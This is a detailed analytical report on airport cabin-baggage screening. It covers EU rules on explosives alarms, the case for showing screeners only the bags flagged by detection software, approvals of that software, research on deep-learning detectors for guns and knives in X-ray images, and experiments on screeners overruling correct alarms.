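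Part of the rule is also unpublished. The 2023 amendment makes cabin baggage screening subject to further provisions in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the main rules, measures with sensitive security information go into such a decision and are not published. The main rules also change often. The Commission amended their predecessor 20 times between 2010 and 2015, and the current consolidated version of the 2015 regulation dates from 1 January 2026. The table above gives the 2023 wording, so an airport would have to check the consolidated text for later changes.

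### Whether the extra searches cost too much

The obvious objection is that these searches need staff and slow the lane. In the illustrative example, the automated decision adds 8.5 searches for every 100 harmless bags, and a search table near its limit can't handle many more.

Hättenschwiler and colleagues' first reply is that false-alarm rates in their study were only slightly higher under the automated decision. In the worked example the rates more than double, so the example may exaggerate the increase. Whether it does depends on how many false alarms screeners would have cleared. In the 2022 experiment, screeners cleared about nine in ten, which is closer to the example.

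Airports can save time without letting screeners overrule alarms. Sterchi found in simulations that throughput fell as the machine's false-alarm rate rose, but that throughput improved when alarms were resolved faster or screeners had a low false-alarm rate themselves. In the 2022 experiment, with electronics removed from the bags, screeners flagged 9% of the harmless images that had no alarm. If every machine alarm had automatically led to a search, those bags would have made up over 40% of the unnecessary searches. Training screeners to flag fewer of them would save work without overruling any explosives alarms, provided that the screeners did not also miss more threats.

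Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave electronics in their bags on C2 scanners, which speeds up the lane, as long as screeners have clear instructions to send every bag that sets off an alarm to secondary screening. A screener under pressure can ignore an instruction, so it is a weaker safeguard than a conveyor that diverts the bag automatically, but it needs no new equipment. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues still recommended that airports consider either an automated decision or clear instructions, citing the further risk that a misplaced alarm distracts the screener from a knife.

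They also expect the machines to improve, and wrote in the 2022 paper that CT scanners could soon have false-alarm rates below 5%. If the illustrative machine's rate fell from 10% to 5% and its hit rate stayed the same, the automated decision would send just under 10% of harmless bags to a search, compared with 5.5% with on-screen resolution. That would halve the number of extra searches. But the estimate came from conversations with airports and manufacturers in February 2020, and manufacturers have an interest in optimistic forecasts.

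The extra searches still take staff time. At a prevalence of one bomb per million bags, the automated decision in the example requires about 266,000 extra searches for each extra bomb it sends to the search table ($0.085 / 0.32$ million). At three minutes each, that is about 13,000 hours, or roughly seven officers for a year. The earlier calculation, in which screeners wrongly cleared only one correct alarm in ten, came to 15 officers. The figure is lower here because the screeners are worse at recognising correct alarms.

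Officers can also miss a bomb when they search the bag that contains it. Trace detection helps because it gives the officer evidence about the material that the X-ray image could not. But the officer will search one harmless bag after another, and may become careless for the same reason that screeners overrule alarms. The hit rates above don't account for bombs missed during the search. In the worked example, the automated decision would lose its advantage if the extra workload made each search about 37% less likely to find a bomb than a search under on-screen resolution ($1 - 54/86$). A decline that large seems unlikely with enough staff, but it could happen at an airport that adopts the automated decision without hiring more officers to search bags.

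## The case for showing screeners only the bags the machine flags

An automated decision prevents screeners from dismissing an explosives alarm. Alarm-only viewing also prevents them from seeing images that have no alarm. A rucksack is still stopped if the cheese in it triggers the alarm, but a bag of clothes that triggers no alarm goes through without a screener seeing its X-ray image.

The main advocates of showing screeners only flagged bags are the companies that sell APIDS, along with a few airports. They argue mainly that a screener who has looked at hundreds of harmless bags is tired and may miss a knife. Smiths Detection (2026) says its software lets operators "bypass routine image review" and concentrate on the bags that need them. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten suppliers, argues more generally that AI doesn't tire or get distracted, so its performance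 stays constant.

Constant performance can be a disadvantage, because software that misses a knife in one image will miss it in that image every time, in every lane that runs the same version. A screener who misses a knife might catch it an hour later, and so might a colleague in the next lane.

### How much work it saves

Suppose the lane with 300 bags an hour and a 9% false-alarm rate for explosives also has APIDS with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The suppliers in CASRA's survey reported APIDS rates from almost zero to 10%, with an average below 5%. If the two kinds of false alarm are independent, explosives detection flags 27 harmless bags an hour and APIDS flags another 14. The screener then looks at 41 images instead of 300. At 15 seconds each, that is about ten minutes of work an hour, so one screener could cover several lanes.

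This works best if the images from all the lanes go to one room, and some suppliers told CASRA that their software can run on servers built for that setup. In 2008, the TSA described a similar layout for checked baggage, with many scanners feeding a few "resolution rooms".

Alarm-only viewing could also save searches, because screeners can't raise false alarms on images they never see. If they viewed every image, they would send about 23 of the lane's 259 unflagged bags to a search every hour, at the 9% false alarm rate that Huegli and colleagues measured with electronics out of the bag. Those searches would take over an hour of an officer's time. Under alarm-only viewing, officers would still spend 81 minutes on the 27 explosives alarms.

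So airports plausibly gain from this arrangement. The Israeli software company SeeTrue (2026), which calls it "image on alarm only", reports that airports using it saw immediate gains in throughput and efficiency. But SeeTrue doesn't name the airports or give any figures.

The flagged images are also more likely to contain a prohibited item. Suppose one bag in 200 contains a knife or another prohibited item, and APIDS flags 85% of such bags. About one APIDS alarm in 13 would then be correct, so a screener would find a real item among the flagged images roughly 16 times as often as among all bags. This should reduce boredom, but it helps little with bombs, because practically every explosives alarm is still false.

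### The legal opening

Since 1 April 2023, European law has allowed software to analyse X-ray images in place of a screener. The European Commission made this change to point 4.1.2.5 in the same amendment that tightened the rules on explosives alarms. A screener must still view every image from a plain X-ray machine, but if the scanner has explosives detection, each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" APIDS. That choice is the legal basis for alarm-only viewing in Europe. The same rule covers the bags that airport staff carry into the secure area.

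Screeners may clear APIDS alarms on screen, but every explosives alarm on a scanner with APIDS needs another screening method. In the example, the screener could therefore clear only 14 of the 41 flagged bags, and the other 27 would go to further screening. In Europe, an airport can't adopt alarm-only viewing without also adopting the automated decision, although people often discuss the two as alternatives.

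Passengers still have to unpack some items at scanners of standards C1 and C2. A screener who looks at every image will notice a forgotten laptop, but an airport that shows screeners only the flagged bags also needs another way to detect one. CASRA asked suppliers how they would provide this, and some had or were planning software that detects large electronics. C3 scanners avoid the problem, which is one reason alarm-only viewing suits the newest CT machines.

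### Approvals and trials

The Commission created three standards for APIDS in 2023 but put their requirements in an unpublished decision. Every European approval so far is for Standard 1.

| Date | Approval | Software |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Netherlands | Smiths Detection |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | SeeTrue |
| November 2025 | Germany | Smiths Detection |
| 7 January 2026 | ECAC list | SeeTrue |
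| 10 April 2026 | ECAC list | Smiths Detection |
| July 2026 | Italy (additional trays) | Smiths Detection |
| July 2026 | United States | SeeTrue |
| August 2026 | United States | Smiths Detection |

The Netherlands was the first country to approve APIDS. Smiths Detection (2024) announced that the Dutch National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism had approved its software, iCMORE. Airport Technology, a trade publication, reported that the approval followed tests by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and that the software met both Standard 1 and extra Dutch requirements. SeeTrue obtained Dutch approval six months later, also after tests at TNO (SeeTrue, 2025). According to Smiths Detection, German police also tested iCMORE against additional national requirements. So two of the first governments to approve APIDS required more than Standard 1, though the contents of the standard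 and the extra requirements are not public.

SeeTrue was the only entry when ECAC published its APIDS list on 7 January 2026. Its approval covers two related CT scanners, the Analogic ConneCT and the Rapiscan 920CT. Smiths Detection joined in April with the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, and ECAC last updated that entry on 28 July. The list includes no detection or false-alarm rates. Each approval covers only certain trays, so the Italian aviation authority tested two other types. According to Smiths Detection, the authority found that the software performed as well with them as with the reference tray.

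Airports have said less about the results of their trials. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport tested a system from the American company Pangiam on a small scale in 2023. It said it would adopt the technology widely if the trial succeeded and the system met European rules. Passenger Terminal Today reported that Pangiam's system had completed an exploratory assessment at TNO, which allowed the trial to move to its next stage.

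Frankfurt went much further. In *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, Fraport, the airport's operator, announced regular use of APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners in all terminals, after several months of joint tests with the German Federal Police. Bielby covered the announcement in January 2026 in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*. A police official called the test results valuable, but the announcement includes none of them. Fraport says the software helps staff evaluate images and that staff make the final decisions about prohibited items. It seems that screeners still view every image, though Fraport doesn't say so outright.

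Fraport also called its deployment the first in Europe. Two weeks earlier, SeeTrue had said airports were already using its software for alarm-only viewing, and CASRA concluded in 2023 that a few airports had APIDS in permanent use. The companies are probably using "first" loosely, although all three statements could be true if the earlier airports were outside Europe or Fraport meant something narrower.

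When Smiths Detection announced the German approval, it called alarm-only viewing an "ambition". Five months later, when ECAC listed the software, the company said that iCMORE delivered "true alarm-only viewing". An approval makes alarm-only viewing possible, but it doesn't show that any airport has adopted it.

In the United States, SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that the TSA had certified its software, which was already running in some lanes for pre-vetted passengers, first in Indianapolis and then at airports serving World Cup cities. In August, Smiths Detection announced that the TSA had certified its software, which identifies the images "requiring operator attention". Neither company said that American officers had stopped looking at the images the software didn't flag.

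### When nobody sees the bag

The main worry about alarm-only viewing is that the software could clear a bag containing a gun when a screener who looked at the image might have caught it.

How often this would happen depends on the software's hit rate, for which the public evidence is poor. Suppliers who answered CASRA's question reported hit rates above 80% for almost all categories, often above 90%, with guns slightly easier to detect than knives. But seven of the ten suppliers published no rate, and one of the other three said only that its rate was high and at least comparable to human operators'. CASRA warns that the figures are not comparable because each company used its own test images. Two of the three answers date from the survey's first round in 2021, and the software has probably improved since.

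Suppose that the software flags a share $H$ of weapons, that screeners accept a share $a$ of its correct alarms, and that they would find a share $u$ of the weapons it misses if they looked at every image. The combined hit rates are

$$H_{\text{all images}} = aH + u(1-H), \qquad H_{\text{alarm-only}} = aH.$$

Alarm-only viewing gives up the last term. With $H = 0.85$ and $u = 0.5$, and a screener who would find 80% of weapons without any software, the rates come out as follows:

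| Weapons found (illustrative) | Screener accepts every correct alarm | Screener dismisses one correct alarm in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Screener without software | 80% | 80% |
| Software, screener views all images | 92.5% | 84% |
| Software, alarm-only viewing | 85% | 76.5% |

Advocates tend to compare the last row with the first, and critics compare it with the second. Both can be right, because software with alarm-only viewing can beat a screener alone and still find fewer weapons than the same software would if someone also looked at the other bags. The comparison with a screener alone also supports the advocates' case less strongly than it appears to. If screeners dismiss one correct alarm in ten, the software needs a hit rate of about 89% to match the 80% that screeners would find unaided.

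Much depends on $u$, which nobody has published for APIDS at a working checkpoint. It could be low, because images that are hard for the software may also be hard for people, and because screeners might stop looking carefully at bags the software has cleared. If $u$ were 0.1, viewing all the other images would add only 1.5 percentage points, and alarm-only viewing would be an easy choice for many airports.

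For explosives, the 2022 experiment at least provides a figure. The hit rates of 85% and 80% estimated from it for the automated decision included bombs that screeners found without an alarm. Without those, both rates fall to 75%, the machine's own hit rate. Screeners in the experiment knew that bombs were fairly common, so they would probably find fewer without an alarm at an airport. APIDS might also recover some of the missed bombs, since a few suppliers told CASRA that their software detects detonators. Even so, ignoring a loss of five to ten points would be odd.

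Supporters of alarm-only viewing have three replies. The first is that the software is certified, so a laboratory has measured its performance before any airport relies on it. That performance should also last, because none of the suppliers in CASRA's survey lets its software learn from live bags. CASRA explains that such software might learn never to raise an alarm, since nearly every bag is harmless. Certification is a serious safeguard, but the required hit rate is not public, so only governments with access to the rate can compare it with their own screeners' performance.

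An airport could also show screeners a random sample of the unflagged images. With one prohibited item per 200 bags and a hit rate of 85%, the software misses 750 items in every million bags. Screeners would see about 70 of these anyway because of explosives alarms, which leaves 680. Viewing 5% of the unflagged images would show screeners about 34 of them. That would stop very few of the missed items, but it could reveal that the software had started to miss more knives than expected. It couldn't do the same for bombs, because they are too rare. If one bag in a million contained a bomb and the scanner missed a quarter of them, a 5% sample would include a missed bomb about once in every 80 million bags. Airports would have to rely on covert tests to learn whether the scanner was missing more bombs than expected.

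The third reply is that officers can still search bags that set off no alarm, at random or because a bag or passenger worries them. A hand search or trace test doesn't depend on the X-ray image, so it can find things that both the software and a screener would miss. An attacker also can't be sure of avoiding a search. But randomly searching one bag in 20 finds at most one missed item in 20, and each search takes much longer than looking at the screen. If an airport spent all the time it saved on random searches, it would have little reason to buy the software.

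### What the screener could still override

Under alarm-only viewing in Europe, the screener's powers depend on what the machine has done:

| Result | What the screener can do |
|---|---|
| Explosives alarm | Cannot clear the bag on screen |
| APIDS alarm only | Can clear the bag on screen or send it to a search |
| No alarm | Does not normally see the image |

A screener can therefore dismiss an alarm for a gun or knife but has almost no way to raise one. This arrangement relies on screeners recognising shapes well enough to dismiss far more false alarms than correct ones. It is nearly the reverse of what Huegli and colleagues propose for explosives.

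The screener can still catch a threat the machine missed if something else in the bag sets off an alarm, because the alarm brings up an image of the whole bag. If explosives detection flags the cheese and APIDS has missed a knife in the side pocket, the screener can send the bag to be searched and tell the search officer where to look. In the example, the screener gets this second chance with only about one in seven harmless-looking bags.

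It is less clear whether a screener may call up an unflagged image. Point 4.1.2.5 allows software to do the analysis but doesn't forbid a screener from looking as well. Another point requires staff to reject or rescreen a bag if the screener can't determine whether it contains a prohibited article. This requirement probably applies only once a screener is examining the bag. Read literally, it could also cover every bag whose image the screener never saw, but that would make the software option pointless.

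Each system's CONOPS and national rules determine whether a supervisor or lane officer can recall an image before the passenger collects the bag. If they can, a suspicion about the passenger could still lead to a second look. Otherwise, the officer would have to stop the bag by hand and send it to a search. ECAC's list names the CONOPS for each system but does not reproduce it.

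## How software learns to find guns and knives in X-ray images

The safety of alarm-only viewing depends on the software that chooses which images a screener sees. The companies that sell APIDS publish little about how well it works, but university researchers have published tests of similar detectors for years. Their work shows how a detector can do well on a benchmark and still raise far too many false alarms.

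### From image to alarm

Duke University and the scanner maker Rapiscan developed one early detector with TSA funding. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built it into a working scanner, alongside the existing explosives detection. The networks are now old, but the steps are still a good introduction.

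The team trained the network on the false-colour images that screeners see, rather than on the Rapiscan scanner's two readings, one at high and one at low X-ray energy. The colours already contain an estimate of the material. They also make the X-ray look more like the photographs on which the network began its training, which have three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue).

The network passes small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels underneath by its weights and adds up the results, so its output is high where the image matches its pattern. Filters in the early layers typically respond to edges, and those in later layers to combinations of edges, such as the curve of a trigger guard. The network learns these patterns from thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the guns and knives. Training gradually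 adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on these images.

The design that Liang and colleagues recommended, Faster R-CNN, then covers the image with reference boxes of many shapes and sizes. It estimates how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind, adjusts the boxes to fit better, and keeps the most promising ones. A second stage scores each remaining box for every class, which here meant firearms, sharp objects, blunt objects and liquids. If several boxes cover the same object, the software keeps the best one. Finally, it displays every box that scores above a chosen threshold. The whole process took about a quarter of a second per bag.

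### What the threshold does

Imagine a test with four bags that each contain a gun and 100 harmless bags. The detector draws seven boxes, listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

| Score | Object in the box | Guns found with the threshold just below this score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Gun | 1 of 4 | 0 of 100 |
| 0.95 | Gun | 2 of 4 | 0 of 100 |
| 0.81 | Hair dryer | 2 of 4 | 1 of 100 |
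| 0.74 | Gun | 3 of 4 | 1 of 100 |
| 0.52 | Camera | 3 of 4 | 2 of 100 |
| 0.45 | Bicycle pump | 3 of 4 | 3 of 100 |
| 0.31 | Gun | 4 of 4 | 3 of 100 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the network finds half of the guns with no false alarms. At 0.7, the same network finds 75% of the guns and flags 1% of harmless bags, and at 0.3 it finds every gun but flags 3% of harmless bags.

Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold and report average precision (AP) instead. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, so it is the positive predictive value counted in boxes. Recall is the share of guns found, which is the hit rate. AP is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

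$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

In a small test, this is roughly the average of the precision at each point where the detector finds another gun:

$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{7}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision (AP) over all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.55 for knives, its mAP for the two classes would be 0.69.

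### Why average precision doesn't give an airport its hit rate

Two detectors can have the same AP and behave quite differently. Suppose detector A finds three of the four guns before it raises any false alarm but never finds the fourth, which gives it an AP of 0.75. Detector B finds all four, but its correct boxes rank first, third, fourth and seventh, which also gives an AP of 0.75. An airport that could tolerate no false alarms in 100 bags would find three guns with A and only one with B, while an airport that could tolerate three false alarms would find all four guns with B.

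AP also depends on how many harmless bags are in the test. If the first example had 1,000 harmless bags instead of 100, the detector would raise ten times as many false alarms at each threshold. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would stay the same, but its AP would fall from 0.83 to 0.59.

Something like this happens with real images. Miao, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SIXray*, released over a million X-ray images from subway stations, of which only 8,929 contained a prohibited item. They trained and tested networks on subsets with different shares of harmless images. One standard network scored as follows:

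| Harmless images per threat image | AP for guns | AP for knives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 88% |
| 100 | 85% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 60% |

The drop is only partly arithmetic. The researchers trained a separate network for each row, and the network for the last subset had fewer examples to learn from, with only 1,000 threat images. Still, an AP of 91% for guns means little without the number of harmless images in the test.

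AP also counts boxes rather than bags. A box is correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. Normally, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. Liang and colleagues show a hammer on which the software drew an extra box around the head alone. The extra box counted as a false positive because it left out the handle, even though the bag should be stopped.

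### Why knives are usually harder than guns

Liang and colleagues' scanner took two pictures of each bag, at nearly right angles. With their recommended network, the results for guns and sharp objects were:

| | AP, each view judged separately | AP, both views together |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Sharp objects | 0.786 | 0.935 |

An X-ray image shows both a laptop and a knife behind it, whereas a photograph would show only the laptop. But their outlines run together in the X-ray, and there is hardly any surface texture to help separate them. In a full bag, a dozen objects may overlap like this. A gun usually keeps a recognisable shape, but a blade seen edge-on is little more than a line, which is why the second view improved the detection of sharp objects so much.

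Both columns used the same network. For the second column, the researchers counted an item as found in both views if the software found it in either, and added up the false alarms from both. This scoring is closer to what matters at a checkpoint, where one good view is enough to stop the bag. The researchers also tried a faster network that skips the candidate stage. It took 0.04 seconds per bag, but its single-view AP was only 0.76 for firearms and 0.41 for sharp objects. They saw no reason to accept the lower accuracy, since a quarter of a second is fast enough for a checkpoint.

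These scores are probably a little high. The collection had 3,480 images of firearms but only 62 different firearms, and the team reused each bag for several scans with small changes to its contents. They kept the two views of a scan together when they divided the images into training and test sets, but they don't mention doing the same for images of the same gun or bag. The network had therefore probably trained on many of the guns in the test set.

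The rule that knives are harder also has exceptions. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, compared ten detectors on six public datasets. Dense metal objects were generally easier to find than plastic bottles and drinks cartons. But guns were among the easy items in SIXray and among the hard ones in PIDray, another large dataset, while knives were easy in one dataset and hard in another. (The score they used for individual items rewards tightly fitting boxes, so some of the variation may concern the boxes rather than whether the software noticed the item.)

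Cani and colleagues added three network designs for detecting overlapping X-ray objects to a modern general-purpose detector, and every one made it worse. The average mAP fell from 0.80 to about 0.73. The researchers suggest that the additions, which date from older detectors, don't fit well with newer ones.

### Where the training images come from

Prohibited items are too rare at checkpoints to supply enough training images, so researchers have to make their own. Liang and colleagues packed bags with clothes, shoes and electronics, added a threat, scanned each bag in several positions and drew boxes around the threats by hand. Their 13,786 images took over 400 hours of work.

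For the PIDray dataset, described in *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put prepared items into the bags of travellers who volunteered at airports, subway stations and railway stations. They scanned the bags on machines from three manufacturers, producing 47,677 images with 12 kinds of item. Annotators drew a box around each item and traced its outline, which took about three minutes per image, or nearly 2,400 hours in total.

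A cheaper method borrows the idea of threat image projection. Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, cut the image of a threat out of its plain background, rotated it at random and chose a position inside a harmless bag. They then calculated each new pixel as

$$I_{\text{new}} = 0.1\, I_{\text{bag}} + 0.9\, I_{\text{threat}},$$

leaving out the brightest threat pixels so that the item wouldn't stand out unnaturally. The software knows where it put the threat, so nobody has to draw a box. The formula is only an approximation of the physics. In a real scan, if half of the X-rays pass through the bag's contents and a fifth pass through the gun, a tenth pass through both, so a faithful method would multiply the two rather than take a weighted average.

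The researchers trained the same network on three sets of equal size and tested it on real images:

| Training images | AP for firearms | AP for knives |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Half real, half merged | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| All merged | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Training on merged images worked fairly well for firearms but much less well for knives, partly because the merged set used only 123 different items, a narrower range than in the real images. When tested on merged images, the networks trained on merged and real images both had an mAP of 0.91, so a developer who tested only on merged images would have missed the problem.

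In the mixed set, merged images replaced half of the real ones instead of adding to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether merged images help a developer who already has real ones. More recent work suggests that artificial images can help. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) reports that images from a generative model improved several detectors on several public datasets. *STING-BEE* (2025) uses CT scans of threat items to calculate how they would look in a flat X-ray from many angles, which gives the network more varied examples than a few stored pictures would.

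### Too many alarms on ordinary bags

If every training image contains a threat, training never penalizes the network for finding something in a harmless bag. In *PIDray*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added 76,809 harmless images to the dataset and trained the same detector with and without them. They counted a test image as flagged if any box scored above 0.5. The detector was wrong 21.4% of the time about whether an image contained a prohibited item when trained without the harmless images, and 4.8% of the time when trained with them. Its average precision (AP) barely changed, rising from 63.2% to 63.7%.

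A second network labels whole images instead of drawing boxes. After training only on images with threats, it had an mAP of 90% but flagged practically every harmless image. Its overall error rate of 61.7% matches the share of harmless images in the test set. The network ranked the images well, but it scored nearly all of them above the threshold, which mAP doesn't measure. A higher threshold might have helped. Adding harmless images to the training set cut the false-alarm rate to almost zero.

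That result may overstate how well the method works. Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020), in *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, tried the same remedy in the Duke project. They added images of ordinary passengers' bags to the staged ones, and the detector raised no false alarms on other ordinary bags. But the staged images came from laboratory prototypes and the ordinary ones from working checkpoints. The researchers suspected that the network was recognising the source of an image, perhaps from noise at its edges or from how closely the bags followed one another on the belt. If it had learned that checkpoint images never contain threats, it could miss real guns at an airport, where all images come from checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues added their harmless images after the original collection, so their network could have used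 a similar shortcut.

Sigman and colleagues' solution was to train two extra networks to guess where an image came from, while training the detector to make them fail. They compared the ordinary bags only with the parts of the staged images that contained no threat, because otherwise the detector might have learned to ignore the threats themselves. On staged images from two vendors, AP rose slightly:

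| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, vendor A | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| Guns, vendor B | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Knives, vendor A | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Knives, vendor B | 0.894 | 0.914 |

But the main purpose was to reduce false alarms on ordinary bags, and the researchers withheld those results for security reasons.

They also assumed that the ordinary bags contained no threats. This is reasonable for guns. They note that the TSA found 4,432 firearms in cabin bags in 2019, or roughly one per 226,000 passengers. Forgotten pocket knives are probably much more common, so some of the supposedly harmless images may have taught the network to ignore knives.

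### Moving to another scanner

Scanners differ in colours, resolution and how worn their parts are. A network trained on images from only one manufacturer's scanners may rely on their particular shade of blue, even though a person hardly notices that another manufacturer's is darker.

The EDS dataset (unrelated to explosive detection systems) was built to measure this problem. It has images from three scanners, and researchers train a detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another. In Cani and colleagues' comparison, the ten detectors had an average mAP between 0.42 and 0.65 on EDS. The same designs, trained and tested on SIXray, scored between 0.83 and 0.91.

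The change of scanner may not explain the whole gap, because EDS also contains different items, including umbrellas, lighters and bottles. EDS has no guns, so it can't show how well gun detection transfers, but it has knives, which were among the hardest items to detect.

A developer can reduce the loss by adapting the detector with unlabelled images from the new scanner. *ALDI-ray* (2025) reports that, on EDS, one such method outperformed both training on a single scanner alone and earlier adaptation methods. *CRaFT-XDet* (November 2026) still calls transfer between scanners a critical challenge. So it makes sense that ECAC approves APIDS software for named scanners rather than for X-ray machines in general.

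### What changes with CT

All the detectors described so far work on flat images, but the APIDS products on ECAC's list run on CT scanners. Because a CT scan is a volume made of small cubes (voxels), the filters have to be three-dimensional, and a box needs six numbers for its position and size instead of four. The computer also has much more data to process, since a block with 500 voxels along each side has 125 million voxels, compared with 250,000 pixels in an image 500 pixels square.

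In return, a laptop no longer overlaps the knife beneath it, and the software can examine a blade from every side. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (2020) reported that an early three-dimensional detector scored about 88% for handguns and 76% for bottles. *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020) then trained a single network to detect several kinds of item.

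Public research on CT has far less data. None of the 15 main public datasets that Cani and colleagues list consists of CT scans. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* explains that CT scans are harder to collect and label, and leaves artificial CT images to future work. Manufacturers have their own scans, so their products may be well ahead of the published detectors. Scores for flat images are a poor guide to how well those products perform, and probably understate how well they detect knives.

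### Items that the software has never seen

An ordinary detector scores only the classes in its training set. If the training images included guns and knives but no batons, the software cannot label a baton, though it may mistake one for an item it was trained on. *Falcon* (2026) notes that most benchmarks still test only a fixed list of common items, such as guns, knives and scissors, so a good result doesn't show how well a detector handles unfamiliar ones.

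One way around this is to connect images with words. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) adapts CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, to X-rays. A user can then name a new kind of item instead of collecting thousands of images of it. Cani and colleagues also describe RAXO, a method that makes detectors for ordinary photographs usable on X-rays without retraining, partly by using pictures from the web.

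Vision-language models can also answer questions about an image. The *STING-BEE* team trained one on 46,642 captioned scans covering 21 categories of threat, and *OneFocus* (2026) presents another for use in real screening. General-purpose models did poorly at first. In *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), GPT-4o answered 47.0% of questions about X-ray images correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6%. These figures are out of date because much stronger models have since replaced both. Even a much higher score on such questions wouldn't show how many guns a model would find or how many harmless bags it would stop.

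## How often screeners overrule correct alarms

The case for letting screeners judge explosives alarms depends on how many correct ones they dismiss. Swiss researchers have published three simulator experiments on this since 2020. The share of correct alarms dismissed ranged from at most about one in ten to more than half.

### Three machines with different false-alarm rates

Huegli and two colleagues tested 122 screeners in the first of these experiments. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosive in simulated bag images. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether screeners would ignore as many alarms on bare explosive from multi-view machines as they had from older single-view ones. The researchers also wanted to know whether a machine with fewer false alarms would do better, so they simulated three:

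| Simulated machine | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | PPV | Screeners' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The sensitive machine resembled the multi-view scanners then in use. The cautious machine told explosives from harmless items about equally well but had a higher cut-off for raising an alarm. The part-time machine was the sensitive one switched on for only a quarter of bags, as an airport might do if it chose bags by passenger and flight risk.

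The PPVs imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. At that prevalence, the part-time machine classifies about 88% of images correctly and the sensitive machine about 81%, even though the part-time machine misses four out of five explosives. Huegli therefore recommends describing a machine by its $d'$ and PPV rather than by accuracy alone.

Screeners found 79 to 88% of complete bombs whichever machine they used, including the one that flagged only 21% of them, and they were confident in their answers. They were less confident about bare explosive, and the two better machines helped a lot with it. But with the sensitive machine, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosive, so they found less of it than the machine would have found alone.

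The same screeners, using the same machine, must have overruled far fewer correct alarms on complete bombs. The combined hit rate was at least 79%, so even if the screeners found every complete bomb that the machine missed, they overruled at most about a quarter of its correct alarms. The false alarm rate was the same for both kinds of threat, so what screeners could see in the image must also have affected their decisions.

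The sensitive machine's alarms would send 86% of bare explosive to a search if the decision were automated, but only about 43% if screeners dismissed half of the alarms. The cautious machine would also reach 43% if screeners accepted 72% of its correct alarms, and it would raise a quarter as many false alarms.

### Whether false alarms cause the overruling

Screeners in this experiment complied with 48% of alarms when half were correct and around 30% when three in ten were, so compliance was close to the PPV. CASRA interprets this as a cry-wolf effect. The pattern looks like probability matching, in which people agree with an alarm about as often as it has been right in the past.

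A perfect screener would produce the same match, though. Someone who accepted every correct alarm and no false ones would comply with exactly 30% of alarms at a PPV of 0.3. If screeners accept a share $a$ of correct alarms and a share $f$ of false ones, then

$$\text{compliance} = a \cdot \text{PPV} + f\,(1 - \text{PPV}),$$

so compliance rises with the PPV even if the screeners' attitude to alarms never changes. With $a = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, for instance, it would be 28% at a PPV of 0.3 and 40% at 0.5. The measured figure at 0.5 was 48%. False alarms probably did make screeners more dismissive, then, but by less than the 20-point difference suggests.

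The screeners with the sensitive machine accepted more correct alarms than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared so many of its false alarms that they sent about as many harmless bags to a search as the screeners with the other two machines. A checkpoint manager would be pleased with that, but not with the result for the bare explosive.

### When electronics stay in the bag

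The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues used harder images instead of changing the machine. They tested 100 screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 98, about half of whom had worked as screeners for less than a year. The simulated bombs, guns and knives were all inside electronic devices, which conceal the components that screeners learn to recognise.

The researchers randomly assigned each screener to one of three conditions. The first group saw the devices in separate trays without automated detection. The second saw the same trays with alarm frames, and the third saw the devices inside packed bags, also with frames. The machine detected 75% of the bombs in both conditions with frames. Before the test, the researchers told screeners the machine's hit and false-alarm rates, and the screeners then practised on 56 images with feedback.

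| | Electronics out | Electronics in |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with correct alarms | 58% | 46% |
| Correct alarms overruled | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms overruled | 87% | 92% |
| Reliance on images with an unflagged bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Reliance on harmless images | 91% | 97% |
| Bombs found by screener and machine together (estimated) | 54% | 39% |

The last row repeats the estimates from the earlier comparison with the automated decision. They are close to those of Huegli and colleagues, who report that screeners' hit rate was about 25 percentage points below the machine's with electronics removed from bags and 35 points below with electronics left inside.

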